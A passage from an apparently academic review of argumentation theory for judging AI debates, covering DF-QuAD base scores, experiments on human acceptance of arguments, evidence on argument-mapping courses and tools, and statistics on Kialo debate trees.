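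These sources of base scores measure different things. Likes measure popularity, and a reliable source can still make a weak argument. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) calls the choice of base scores critical but underexplored, and notes that most earlier work used small, artificial graphs. The choice can determine the verdict. Without a supporter, raising R's base score from 0.5 to 0.9 gives R a strength of 0.422 with E and 0.506 without E, so a cut-off of 0.5 now gives the same verdicts as the in/out rule.

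People may also find it easier to give a range than an exact number. *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* (2025) lets them give intervals and corrects those that are inconsistent with one another.

In AI debate, the debaters can't set their own base scores, because each would give its own arguments the maximum. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* describes a system in which the agent that writes an argument also scores it. The system's designers chose the scores in the worked example for illustration and didn't test them against any data.

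A judge who sets the base scores after reading the whole debate could also count an attack twice. Suppose the judge finds D convincing and therefore gives C a base score of 0.25 instead of 0.5. DF-QuAD then lowers C's score again because D attacks C. To avoid this, the judge should score each argument before seeing the replies to it.

### Whether a score is a probability of truth

On a tree that contains only attacks, a DF-QuAD score can be read exactly as a probability. Suppose each of the six arguments in the patch dispute has an independent 50% chance of being sound, and we leave the unsound ones out of the graph. This gives 64 equally likely graphs. R is present and accepted in 15 of them, so its probability of acceptance is 0.234, the same as its score.

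This also explains why repetition distorts the result. Two copies of an objection are not independent, because they are either both sound or both unsound. Treating them as one objection gives a claim the correct probability of 0.25, but DF-QuAD counts the second copy as new information and gives 0.125.

Even without repetition, 0.234 is the chance that R survives the objections in the graph, not the chance that the patch is safe. The debaters may have missed an objection, and the calculation assumes that any sound objection that survives is decisive. A patch can be safe even if nobody has tested the payment module.

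Other formulas have a looser connection to probability. *Attacker and Defender Counting Approach for Abstract Argumentation* (2015) warns that its strengths are meaningful only relative to one another. *Many-valued Argumentation, Conditionals and a Probabilistic Semantics for Gradual Argumentation* (2022) shows how to interpret gradual scores as probabilities, but some ordinary properties of probability no longer hold. In *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022), the root's strength converts exactly into a text classifier's predicted probability because the researchers built the graph and the formula from the classifier, so the result is only as accurate as the classifier.

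Bayesian methods start from probability instead. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) measures an argument's strength by how far it should change a rational person's beliefs. For example, if 20% of safe patches and 40% of unsafe ones leave the payment module untested, learning that the module is untested halves the odds that the patch is safe, so a probability of one in two falls to one in three. Hearing the same fact again changes nothing. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) expresses strength as log-odds, whose sign shows which side an argument favours and whose size shows how strongly.

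The Bayesian approach needs estimates of how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, and an argument graph doesn't contain them. Designers who prefer a gradual formula could instead check, on many debates with known answers, whether about 70% of the claims it scores at 0.7 are true. Han and colleagues' accuracy figures measure only how often a score falls on the correct side of 0.5, so they don't answer this question.

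## Whether human verdicts follow the formal rules

A formal rule can compute a verdict from an argument graph, but the judge in an AI debate may be a person. If people already accept the arguments that the rule accepts, computing the verdict only saves them effort. When their verdict differs from the rule's, either the person has overlooked a relevant consideration or the graph has left one out.

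### How much an answered objection still hurts

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested whether people's confidence in an argument returns once another argument defeats its attacker. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai and gave them six sets of three arguments. In one set, the first argument is that Alex's car battery isn't working, so the car will halt. The objection is that the car got a new battery today, so the battery works. The reply is that the garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery.

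Participants rated the first argument's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average was 5.9 when they saw the first argument alone, 4.0 when they also saw the objection, and 5.2 when they saw the reply as well. The reply therefore restored a little under two-thirds of the lost confidence, whereas under Dung's rules it fully restores the first argument's acceptance.

Rahwan and colleagues suggest that participants set aside their own doubts for the sake of the experiment, and that hearing one objection brings the other doubts back. They advise designers of software that argues with people to avoid raising objections, even ones the software can answer.

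In 2021, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the experiment online in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*. Among the 103 people who finished, the average rating was 5.61 for the first argument alone and 5.21 after the reply. A second group saw all three arguments at once, so no objection could surprise them, but their average was no higher, at 5.12. A third group first read the general rules behind the arguments, such as the rule that a closed garage can't change a battery. Their ratings were higher throughout but fell by a similar amount. These results weaken the explanation about returning doubts.

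Rahwan and colleagues' data suggest a simpler explanation. A separate group of 18 people rated the objection's conclusion at 5.1 on its own and 4.1 after reading the reply. On this scale, 4 means "as false as true", so the reply left the objection at about even odds, which is reasonable because someone could have changed the battery at home. A person who still half believes the objection has good reason to be less sure that the car will halt. Gradual formulas such as DF-QuAD predict the same pattern, because a weakened objection still counts against its target.

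Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues add that participants may have had a different graph in mind. "The battery isn't working" and "the battery works" contradict each other, so a reader could see each as attacking the other. If every attack in the example is mutual, grounded semantics accepts none of the three arguments.

In a second experiment, Rahwan and colleagues gave 47 people arguments on which grounded and preferred semantics disagree. In one example, the first argument is that Cody does not fly, so he can't escape by flying. The objection is that Cody is a bird, so he flies. One reply to the objection is that he is a rabbit, and another is that he is a cat. The two replies attack each other, so grounded semantics leaves all four arguments undecided. Preferred semantics accepts the first argument, because either reply defeats the objection.

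People's confidence recovered about as much with two conflicting replies as with one, which Rahwan and colleagues take as evidence for preferred semantics. But each group had only about two dozen people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The example was also unusually easy, since anyone can see that neither a rabbit nor a cat is a bird. People might be less confident in an example where two witnesses call each other liars.

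### Conflicting witnesses on a treasure island

Cramer and Guillaume (2019) used witnesses of this kind in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, partly to keep participants' general knowledge from affecting the results. They asked 61 undergraduates to imagine looking for treasure on an island where some of the inhabitants lie. In each argument, an islander names a place to dig and often adds that another islander is untrustworthy.

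Each student worked on six of twelve graphs, which had three to eight arguments each. The students saw both the text and the graph, with instructions to trust an islander unless they had good reason not to. They marked each argument "accept", "reject" or "undecided", discussed it in a small group, and then gave a final answer individually.

Cramer and Guillaume compared the answers with six semantics, including CF2, which goes through the graph one cycle at a time, in the direction of the attacks, and accepts as many arguments in each cycle as it can without conflict. Suppose three islanders in a circle each call the next one a liar, all three call a fourth a liar, and the fourth calls a fifth a liar. Grounded and preferred semantics leave all five undecided. CF2 allows a reader to believe any one of the first three, and whichever one the reader picks, the fourth is rejected and the fifth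 is accepted.

The table shows how often three of the semantics predicted the students' final answers. An answer is coherent if it fits the student's other answers under rules that all six semantics share, such as rejecting anything that an accepted argument attacks.

| Students | CF2 | Grounded | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 75.5% | 75.0% | 68.4% |
| The 49 with more than 80% coherent answers | 82.2% | 82.8% | 75.2% |
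| The 27 of those 49 who coherently departed from grounded semantics at least once | 79.8% | 73.1% | 73.7% |

The other three semantics did no better than preferred semantics across all the students. The score for grounded semantics is less impressive than it looks. Grounded semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student who ticked "undecided" at any sign of conflict would match it most of the time. Cramer and Guillaume think many students did this.

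CF2 best predicted the verdicts of the 27 students in the last row. But Cramer and Guillaume selected those students because they had departed from grounded semantics, which puts grounded semantics at a disadvantage. CF2's lead over preferred semantics is more informative, although CF2 did worse on two arguments in a graph with a six-argument cycle. Cramer and van der Torre later developed a variant of CF2 called SCF2, drawing on formal principles and studies of human judgement.

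CF2 and grounded semantics differ only on graphs with cycles, which a debate protocol can rule out. The choice between them therefore matters less to a debate judge than the fact that people only partly regain confidence in an argument after an attack on it is rebutted.

### Readers who supply their own links

In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, Sylwia Polberg and Anthony Hunter had people read one of two dialogues in five stages. At each stage, participants said how much they agreed with each statement and why, and decided for themselves which statements attacked or supported which others. The resulting graphs often differed from the intended ones. Some participants said two statements were connected but weren't sure how.

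In the patch dispute, a reader might draw a direct attack from E (the payment module imports a changed file) to R (the patch is safe). The original graph connects them only by a chain of three attacks, which argumentation theorists call an indirect attack. Polberg and Hunter could explain many of their participants' extra attacks as indirect attacks. A reader might also draw a support link from B to R, because B answers an objection to R. In Dung's theory, this is defence, but defence could not account for all the support links participants saw. Polberg and Hunter therefore favour graphs with explicit support.

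Polberg and Hunter's findings also support using degrees of belief, since participants expressed more than three levels of agreement. The epistemic approach sets rules for degrees of belief, and participants' answers fitted some of these rules better than they fitted Dung's semantics. This is partly because some of the rules are less demanding and don't require anyone to believe an unattacked argument. How strongly participants agreed with a statement did not always match how strong they thought its links were, which supports giving links their own weights. Polberg and Hunter describe their findings as indicative and call for further studies.

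### Whether seeing the graph helps

Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, tested whether a graph brings people's ratings closer to the principles behind some gradual semantics. After a short tutorial, 98 master's students in Belgrade with no background in argumentation theory rated the strength of arguments from 1 to 4 in 16 tasks. Of these students, 57 saw the text with a graph and 41 saw only the text. The table gives the average percentage of answers that complied with each principle.

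| Principle | What it requires | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Adding unconnected arguments doesn't change a ranking | 73.1% | 88.8% |
| Anonymity within tasks | Arguments in matching positions get equal ratings | 71.5% | 91.4% |
| Anonymity between tasks | Graphs of the same shape get the same ranking, whatever their topic | 24.9% | 63.5% |
| Void precedence | An unattacked argument is stronger than an attacked one | 47.3% | 73.0% |
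| Maximality | An unattacked argument gets the highest rating | 38.8% | 57.2% |

The graph improved compliance with every principle, but this doesn't show that it improved judgement, because participants who had the graph could see which attacks the researchers had in mind, while the text-only group had to guess.

Some of the principles also require people to ignore relevant information. In one task, two historians say a painter had only one wife but disagree about her nationality, and a man called Roger says the painter had several. In another, two detectives say Carla committed a murder but disagree about the weapon, and her son says she is innocent. The graphs have the same shape, so the anonymity principle requires the same ranking in both. A reader who discounts the son because he has a motive to lie, but takes Roger seriously, breaks the principle for a good reason.

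Maximality is also too strong, as Vesic and colleagues acknowledge, because people may doubt an argument that nobody has attacked. Formulas with base scores, such as DF-QuAD, allow for such doubt and don't require maximality.

Later experiments found less benefit from graphs. Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, recruited 1,048 people online and gave each person one set of three arguments, with no tutorial. Some read the claim that it won't rain today, the objection that the clouds mean rain, and the reply that these are cumulus clouds, which don't produce rain. To comply with reinstatement, participants had to rate the claim above the objection and no higher than the reply.

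Only 10.3% to 16.5% of each group complied, and the graph made no significant difference. Someone who picked all three ratings at random from the five-point scale would comply 16% of the time.

This result doesn't contradict that of Rahwan and colleagues, who measured how confidence in a conclusion changed as new arguments arrived, whereas Petrović and colleagues asked participants to rate the strength of each argument once. Participants who read about the rain without a graph rated the claim 2.30, the objection 3.16 and the reply 4.14 on average. Petrović and colleagues point out that the objection came with a reason and the claim did not. A gradual formula can produce the same order. For example, with base scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6 for the claim, objection and reply, DF-QuAD gives final strengths of 0.136, 0.32 and 0.6.

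*Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026) describes a second experiment that partly replicated the benefit of graphs, but the benefit did not extend to the newly tested principles, including reinstatement. A brief tutorial improved compliance with several principles. Participants who didn't see a graph also did better if they worked on graphs themselves, especially if they drew one. Participants still had trouble with reinstatement, a possible sign, according to the paper, that ordinary people's idea of defending an argument differs from researchers'.

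### Errors or background knowledge

These departures may be mistakes that a formal rule would correct. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues note that people reason poorly about probability, but this is not generally seen as a reason to reject probability theory. Among the participants who saw graphs in Vesic and colleagues' experiment, those who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer complied more with the principles (a correlation of 0.34). This suggests that some departures come from hasty thinking.

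If so, a debate judge should get some training and a graph of the arguments, decide whether each argument and attack is sound, and let a rule compute the verdict. This would help a judge who agrees that the defender has answered all ten objections but still feels that a claim with so many objections must be wrong.

The other reading is that people know things the graph leaves out. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, compared people's evaluations of arguments in plain English with the results of a formal theory. The two matched in most cases, and the significant exceptions seemed to come from implicit knowledge. If so, a computed verdict could be worse than the judge's own. A judge who knows that drivers often change batteries at home is right to doubt the reply about the closed garage, even if neither debater mentions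 this fact.

Background beliefs can also be wrong. Some of Petrović and colleagues' participants read the claim that it doesn't matter whether people drink natural or laboratory-made water, the objection that natural things are healthier, and the reply that the two kinds of water are chemically identical. Participants rated this reply about 3.6 on average, compared with 4.1 for the reply about the clouds. Petrović and colleagues attribute the lower rating to a bias in favour of natural things. In AI debate, the judge usually knows less than the debaters, so the judge's background beliefs need checking too.

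The experiments can't show how often each reading is right, because they compare people's verdicts with a formal rule's, not with the correct answers. Researchers could find out by using debates with known answers and checking both the computed verdict and the judge's own against them.

A protocol could include a question for judges who disagree with the computed verdict about which argument or link they reject. Polberg and Hunter found that people don't necessarily disclose the knowledge behind their judgements, so an explicit question is needed. It may help to ask about single sentences, since Müller and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to say which sentences they accept than which arguments. If the judge names a missing fact, the protocol can add it to the graph and let both debaters reply. If the judge accepts every argument and link that led to the verdict but still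 rejects the verdict, a mistake is more likely.

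## Whether argument mapping improves reasoning

Training might help judges who make mistakes when they work through a graph. Since the late 1990s, some teachers of critical thinking have built courses around argument mapping (drawing reasoning as boxes and arrows). Supporters of mapping often cite these courses as evidence that maps help people reason.

Most of the research on argument mapping is about courses, where it is hard to separate the effect of the diagrams from the effect of good teaching. Higher test scores after a course also don't show that people judge an argument better when they read it as a map, or that a group reaches better conclusions with a mapping tool than in an ordinary discussion. Experiments on reading and group decisions are more relevant to AI debate, because a debate judge has to reach a verdict from a record that others have written.

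### Measuring a gain in reasoning

Researchers use many different tests, so they convert the results into effect sizes to compare them. The most common effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. If a class's scores follow a bell curve, an average student who improves by 0.7 standard deviations would beat about 76% of the class's original scores. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested treating 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

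Some studies compare the same students before and after a course, while others compare students who took the course with students who didn't. A before-and-after gain includes whatever the students would have learned anyway. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) cites an estimated effect size of 0.11 for one semester at university without special training. It also cites Abrami and colleagues' analysis of 117 studies, which found an average effect size of 0.34 for critical-thinking teaching of all kinds.

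### What mapping courses achieve

Tim van Gelder developed a course at the University of Melbourne in which students spent most of the semester mapping arguments with software called Reason!Able, the predecessor of Rationale. His students gained about 0.8 on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which consists of short reasoning puzzles. Philosophers at Monash University were sceptical and agreed to compare results. The Monash students started slightly ahead but improved far less.

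The Monash group then suspected a founder effect, in which a method succeeds because its enthusiastic inventor is teaching it. To test this, Charles Twardy, an inexperienced teacher from outside Melbourne, took over the lectures. As Twardy reports in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* (2004), his class of about 135 students gained 0.72, although he thought he had taught the first half of the course poorly. This weakens the founder explanation but doesn't eliminate it, because van Gelder still taught two of the nine discussion groups and had designed the course.

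Van Gelder's 2015 review pooled 26 before-and-after studies, many unpublished, of one-semester mapping courses in Australia, Europe and the United States. The average gain, weighted toward larger studies, was about 0.7. In the 15 most intensive courses it was 0.85. These courses also had more homework and more skilled instructors, so the difference doesn't show that extra mapping alone produces larger gains.

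*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) used a comparison group and a different test. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers. The 56 students in the comparison group took other courses. The researchers couldn't assign places at random, but for the comparison group they tried to recruit students who had wanted to join the seminar and found it full.

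Both groups took logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, at the start and end of the semester. Seminar students improved by 2.6 questions, compared with 0.5 in the other group, an effect size of 0.71. Seminar students started with lower scores, and students with low scores tended to improve more. Adjusting for this reduced their advantage from about 2.1 questions to 1.5.

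Cullen and colleagues also had a grader score essays without knowing who wrote them. Fifteen seminar students scored higher than 44 students from a philosophy lecture course, with an effect size of 0.87. The seminar students structured their essays better and understood the arguments more accurately.

Christopher Dwyer and his colleagues in Galway ran a series of smaller trials. In *An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2012), 74 psychology students either took an eight-week online mapping course or had no instruction. The mapping students improved more in critical thinking overall and in argument analysis.

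*The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (2011) describes a more informative trial, because one group learned to write hierarchical outlines, which show the structure of an argument in indented text. The trial divided 81 students among mapping, outlining and no training. After eight weeks, both trained groups did better than the untrained group at inductive reasoning. The mapping group also did better than the untrained group at evaluation, and the outlining group did better at analysis. The mapping and outlining groups did not differ significantly, but with an average of 27 students per group, the trial could have missed a moderate difference.

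One result unfavourable to mapping comes from *The effects of argument mapping-infused critical thinking instruction on reflective judgement performance* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2015), which randomly assigned 81 students to mapping, outlining or no training. The study tested reflective judgement, the ability to reason about questions that have no certain answer. Mapping helped students who were initially less inclined to think critically, but those who were more inclined to do so got worse. Scores rose in both the outlining and untrained groups. Mapping may interfere with habits that already work well, but splitting 81 students by training and inclination leaves about 14 in each group, so the decline needs replication.

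### Diagrams, practice or good teaching

The Princeton students spent about five and a half hours a week on mapping exercises and received detailed individual feedback, with three instructors for each class of fifteen. The comparison group had no training in argument analysis, so intensive teaching could account for much of the difference. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe follow-up experiments in which students learn the same analysis with either prose or diagrams.

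Results from other subjects also suggest that active practice alone can have large effects. Twardy cites a survey of introductory physics courses in which students gained 2.18 standard deviations with interactive teaching and 0.88 with traditional teaching. He notes that the comparison with critical thinking is loose because the physics students were also learning the subject of the test.

Defenders of mapping can reply that diagrams make practice and feedback more effective. A teacher can see from a map exactly where a student has misunderstood an argument, whereas vague wording in an essay can hide the mistake. In Twardy's course, a two-letter comment on a map was often enough for a student to find and correct an error. This is a good reason to use maps in teaching, but a judge who receives a finished map in a debate gets neither the practice nor the feedback.

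The tests raise another problem. Twardy argues that his course didn't teach to the test, because the questions on the California test are unlike mapping exercises. In one, students work out what must be true if Susan and Andrew both eat out whenever Mark is late for dinner. Independent assessments of essays and a second critical-thinking test also favoured the Melbourne method. But Cullen and colleagues note that the two versions of the California test are not equivalent and share some questions. In recent studies that used both the California test and LSAT questions, the effect on the LSAT questions was a third as large. The effect of 0.71 at Princeton shows that mapping courses can produce large gains on a better test, but they don't always do so.

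Motivation can distort the results too. Students will seem to have learned less than they did if they don't try hard on the final test, and more if they try harder than they did at the start. In the early Melbourne studies, the better of each student's two test results therefore counted for 5% of the course mark.

Van Gelder acknowledges that nobody had run a large randomised trial of mapping courses. Universities find it difficult to randomly assign students to two versions of a course that differ only in whether students draw maps. He argues that the before-and-after gains are still too large to explain by a semester at university. Subtracting the 0.11 gain expected from a semester alone leaves about 0.6 of the 0.7 gain.

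There have been more studies since then, but the evidence hasn't improved much. *Charting the field* (2025) reviews 45 studies of argument visualisation in higher education. Of these, 34 were quasi-experiments, which typically compare groups formed without random assignment, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. Nine measured success mainly by the maps students produced, although making maps is very close to what the courses taught. The review describes the tools as promising but says the lack of randomised trials and common measures prevents firm conclusions.

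Crudele and Raffaghelli (2023), in *Promoting critical thinking through argument mapping*, tested one group of Italian undergraduates three times over a four-day course. The students got better at understanding argumentative texts and at critical thinking. There was no comparison group, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the maps and how much from four days of practice.

Intensive argument mapping courses probably improve reasoning more than ordinary university study does. The evidence that the diagrams themselves cause the improvement is much weaker, because outlining did about as well in the one trial that compared mapping with outlining on critical thinking.

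### Reading a map instead of prose

Experiments on reading argument maps are closer to a judge's task, because someone else has prepared the map. In *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2010), 400 students spent ten minutes studying arguments about whether computers can think. Some read prose, and others read a map in colour or in black and white. The map readers remembered more but did no better on a comprehension test.

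*An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013) repeated this comparison with 131 students, who studied either in a lecture hall or alone in a booth. In the memory test, students saw a claim followed by "because" or "but" and had to supply the reason or objection. Out of 28 points, map readers in the lecture hall averaged 8.0 and text readers 5.8. In the booths, the averages were 6.2 and 4.3. The test's format may have favoured map readers, because the maps linked claims with the same kind of words.

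The comprehension test is more relevant to AI debate because it tested a skill that a judge also needs. Students had to say whether each of twelve statements supported or opposed the main claim. A statement that attacks an objection, for example, supports the claim. Map readers averaged about 6.6 correct answers and text readers about 7.2, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Guessing would give an average of 6, so neither group had understood much, and the test could hardly have detected a benefit from either format.

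Dwyer and colleagues suggest that students may have concentrated on memorising because they expected a test. The students had also been reading prose for years, but had attended only one 50-minute introductory lecture on mapping. More training might have produced a benefit, though the experiment can't show that it would.

A second experiment, with 286 students, varied the size of the argument and tested memory again a week later, when 199 of them returned. The argument was about whether aggression has biological causes, and students had 15 minutes to study it. The table gives the average scores out of 24.

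| Size of argument | Map, same day | Prose, same day | Map, a week later | Prose, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 statements | 10.8 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| 50 statements | 6.5 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

People who studied maps remembered more than people who read prose on the same day, but a week later the difference wasn't significant. Both groups remembered less of the 50-statement argument than of the 30-statement one, so maps don't remove the limit on how much people can take in. Dwyer and colleagues had expected maps to help most with the larger argument, because prose makes a reader hold more in mind at once. Instead, the average advantage of maps was 3.1 points for the smaller argument and 1.2 points for the larger one, although this difference wasn't significant either.

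In a third experiment, 136 students first read a text about the right to bear arms. They then filled in the blanks in a map or an outline, or summarised part of the text on a blank page. On a memory test out of 24, the averages were 9.4 for mapping, 7.8 for outlining and 4.8 for summarising. Mapping and outlining both beat summarising but didn't differ significantly from each other. Dwyer and colleagues conclude that arranging statements in a hierarchy may matter more than laying them out in space.

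For AI debate, this suggests testing indented text as well as diagrams. Indented text would also be easier to give to an AI judge that reads only text. The weak results for larger arguments are a reason to show the judge one contested branch at a time.

None of these experiments asked people to decide whether the main claim was true. A judge who can reread the debate doesn't need to remember it well, so better immediate recall is only weak evidence that mapping would improve the verdict.

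### Teams that build a model of the evidence

Some of the largest reported gains come from BARD, a system that helps teams build Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a graph of events or conditions, with arrows showing causal influence and numbers giving the probability of each one given its causes. The user enters evidence and the program updates the probabilities. In BARD, team members first work alone, then see and discuss each other's work anonymously. The system also provides a template for the final report.

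*Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) describes a randomised trial funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The researchers assigned 198 people to 25 teams that used BARD and 58 people to work alone with Google's office software. The participants worked on three problems over five weeks, and markers scored their probabilities and explanations against a list of correct points.

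The BARD teams did much better than the people working alone on all three problems, with effect sizes of 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4. Each effect size is the difference in average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores of people working alone. The markers weren't told which group wrote each report, although the BARD template gave some clues. To check for bias, the researchers reformatted some reports to look as if they came from the other group, but this had no detectable effect on the scores.

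One problem tested a pattern of reasoning called explaining away. Wet grass, for example, makes it more likely both that it rained and that a sprinkler was on. If we then learn that it rained, the probability that the sprinkler was on should fall back to its original level, but people often don't lower it enough. An argument graph could show that the rain undercuts the inference from the wet grass to the sprinkler, but not how far the probability should fall. A Bayesian network calculates this from the probabilities it is given.

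The trial compared teams using BARD with individuals using ordinary software, so it can't show how much of the gain came from teamwork. The researchers didn't test teams using ordinary software, but they think it highly unlikely that such teams would have matched the BARD teams, and they cite two other experiments in support. In one, individuals working alone with BARD beat individuals using a word processor, with an effect size of 0.8. In the other, people improved the structure of their networks after seeing other people's proposals.

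About half the participants in each group had dropped out by the end. Unlike a person working alone, a team could still submit a report after losing members, so 21 of the 25 teams finished the last problem. People who found the work easier may have been more likely to stay, which could have raised the scores of both groups.

The three problems also favored BARD, because they suited Bayesian networks and came with the probabilities needed to calculate a correct answer. Debaters would often disagree about such probabilities, and a program can't settle that disagreement. BARD is good evidence for letting software do the calculation once people agree on the inputs. It is much weaker evidence for argument maps, which show claims and objections without numbers.

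### Mapping tools against ordinary forums

Mapping tools have done worse in comparisons with online forums. In *On Online Collaboration and Construction of Shared Knowledge*, Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues (2016) asked people to discuss and predict the price of a commodity using a forum, an argument-mapping platform, or a mapping platform with added information about the participants and their activity. Collaboration was best on the forum and worst on the plain mapping platform, which removed the most conversation and social information.

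Iandoli and colleagues explain this with a theory of how people establish common ground. In a conversation, people signal whether they have understood each other and clear up misunderstandings as they go. When they use a map, they add finished statements to a shared diagram, which leaves little room for this. The researchers therefore recommend adding social feedback and ways to negotiate meaning to mapping tools.

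Their earlier study, *Socially augmented argumentation tools* (Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues, 2014), suggests that such additions help. Some participants used a mapping tool with a "Debate Dashboard" that showed information about the participants and their interactions. This group found the tool easier to use, understood each other better and made more accurate individual decisions than people who used the same tool without the dashboard. The researchers found no sign that the dashboard made the arguments worse. Since both groups used maps, the gain in accuracy doesn't show that mapping works better than a forum.

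*Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate* (Quinto, 2018) reports a test comparing a forum with an argument tool among supporters of a large political party. The forum produced more activity and more ideas, and its users thought they had collaborated better. The argument tool reduced the number of self-referential arguments and encouraged people to view and rate each other's posts. The better tool therefore depends on whether a group wants more ideas or more attention to the ideas it already has.

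The lower activity on mapping tools may not matter for AI debate, because AI debaters don't need to enjoy working together. The loss of common ground could matter more, because a judge may misread a short statement without its context. A debate system could preserve the context by linking each node to the transcript passage where the debater made the claim. The judge could then use the map to find the contested point and the transcript to check what the debater meant.

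### The effort and training that maps require

Van Gelder says that even people with a background in philosophy find it difficult to draw a good argument map. Students need many exercises of increasing difficulty and feedback from someone who maps well, and few people can provide that feedback. *Charting the field* adds that mapping can overload beginners, who struggle to organise and link claims. Of its 45 studies, 16 reported no training, and 18 mainly taught students how to use the software.

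Training also leads people to drop out. In a larger IARPA trial of BARD and three other systems, the share of volunteers who dropped out during training was roughly proportional to the length of the training, and the organisers ended the trial early. In the BARD team's own trial, training took only about two hours, but participants in the BARD group were still more than twice as likely to drop out during it as those working alone.

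In AI debate, the debaters could draw the map, but the judge would still need to understand its conventions to read it. Twardy found that his students' most common error was to draw linked premises, such as "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal", as separate reasons. A reader who trusted such a map would think that either premise could support the conclusion without the other. Students got better at avoiding this error, but it persisted throughout the course.

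Neil Thomason devised two simple rules that helped Twardy's students check their maps. One of them, the "Rabbit Rule", requires every meaningful term in a conclusion to appear in each separate reason for it. If a debater argues that a patch is safe because a trial run caused no faults, the word "safe" is missing from the reason. Applying the rule reveals the unstated premise that a patch is safe if it causes no faults in a trial, which the opponent can then attack. The students had memorized the rule, but they broke it on almost every map for the first half of the semester. Twardy suspects they were filling in the missing premises in their heads without noticing.

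The "Holding Hands" rule requires each meaningful term in a premise to appear in another premise of the same reason or in the conclusion. It catches arguments that pass the Rabbit Rule even though their premises don't connect, such as "Socrates is a man, and all elephants are mortal, so Socrates is mortal". A program could apply both rules to the debaters' maps before the judge reads them, although it would have to recognise when different words mean the same thing. The rules check only whether the terms connect, so the judge would still have to decide whether the premises are true.

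## Pro and con trees built by crowds

On Kialo, a debating website that opened in August 2017, strangers build each argument tree together and correct one another's work, whereas in a mapping course each student draws a map and a teacher corrects it. Researchers have copied hundreds of thousands of claims from Kialo's public debates, so there is good evidence of what happens to an argument tree as it grows.

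### Kialo and its rivals

A Kialo debate starts with a thesis, such as "Humans should stop eating animal meat". Users add pros and cons beneath the thesis, then more beneath those. Each pro or con applies only to the claim directly above it, so a con beneath a con helps the thesis. Claims have to be short and make a single point. An open question can have several theses, each with its own tree.

Any user can suggest a change to a claim, and the debate's moderators accept or reject it. Moderators can also move, merge and delete claims. Readers rate a claim's impact on the claim above it from 0 to 4, and can't see other people's votes until they have cast their own. If a claim belongs in two places, a link can make it appear in both.

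Debategraph connects claims in a network instead of a tree, and readers move from one claim to its neighbours. Argüman, an open-source project that developers in Turkey started in 2014, labelled replies "because", "but" or "however". It displayed the whole tree at once, which made large debates hard to read. Its website was offline by 2023. The Deliberatorium, from MIT, organised proposed solutions to a problem, with arguments for and against each one.

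### Size, depth and unanswered claims

In *Reassessing the Impact of Reading Behaviour in Online Debates*, Thieyre, Beynier and colleagues (2024) collected 2,959 public Kialo debates with 377,182 current claims. The table shows how much the debates and claims vary.

| | Median | 90th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in a debate | 56 | 305 | 3,539 |
| Levels below the thesis | 5 | 9 | 35 |
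| Direct replies to a claim | 0 | 3 | 152 |
| Votes on a claim | 0 | 4 | 709 |

At least half of the claims have no reply, which can happen without neglect because every tree has many end points. If each answered claim had exactly two replies, just over half of the claims would still be unanswered. Some unanswered claims are also facts that nobody disputes. The missing replies become a problem when someone applies the in/out rule to the tree, because an objection that nobody got round to answering then defeats its target just as an unanswerable one would.

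Earlier collections differ in size. In *Who has the last word?*, Boschi, Young and colleagues (2019) analysed 1,511 trees from January 2020, excluding those with fewer than 20 claims. The trees had a mean of 204 claims and a median of 68. In most of them, 40% to 60% of replies supported the claim they answered. *Exploring Discourse Structures for Argument Impact Classification* (2021) describes *Kialo* data from 2019 that covers 47,219 claims on 741 topics.

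Most claims change after users post them. *Learning From Revisions* (Skitalinskaya, Klaff and Wachsmuth, 2021) found 124,312 edited claims in the 1,628 debates on the site by June 2020. These claims averaged 1.7 revisions, and one had 36. *To Revise or Not to Revise* (Skitalinskaya and Wachsmuth, 2023) added 86,482 unedited claims from the same debates, which puts the edited share at about 58%. The true share may differ slightly because the 2023 paper left out claims that users first edited in the six months after June 2020 and claims whose edits someone had reversed.

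Neither collection includes a count of claims that moved to another part of the tree. Skitalinskaya and colleagues noticed that when a revision changed a claim's meaning, it was usually because someone had restructured the debate. They removed these revisions, so their figures mostly describe changes of wording and added links.

### How the faults arise

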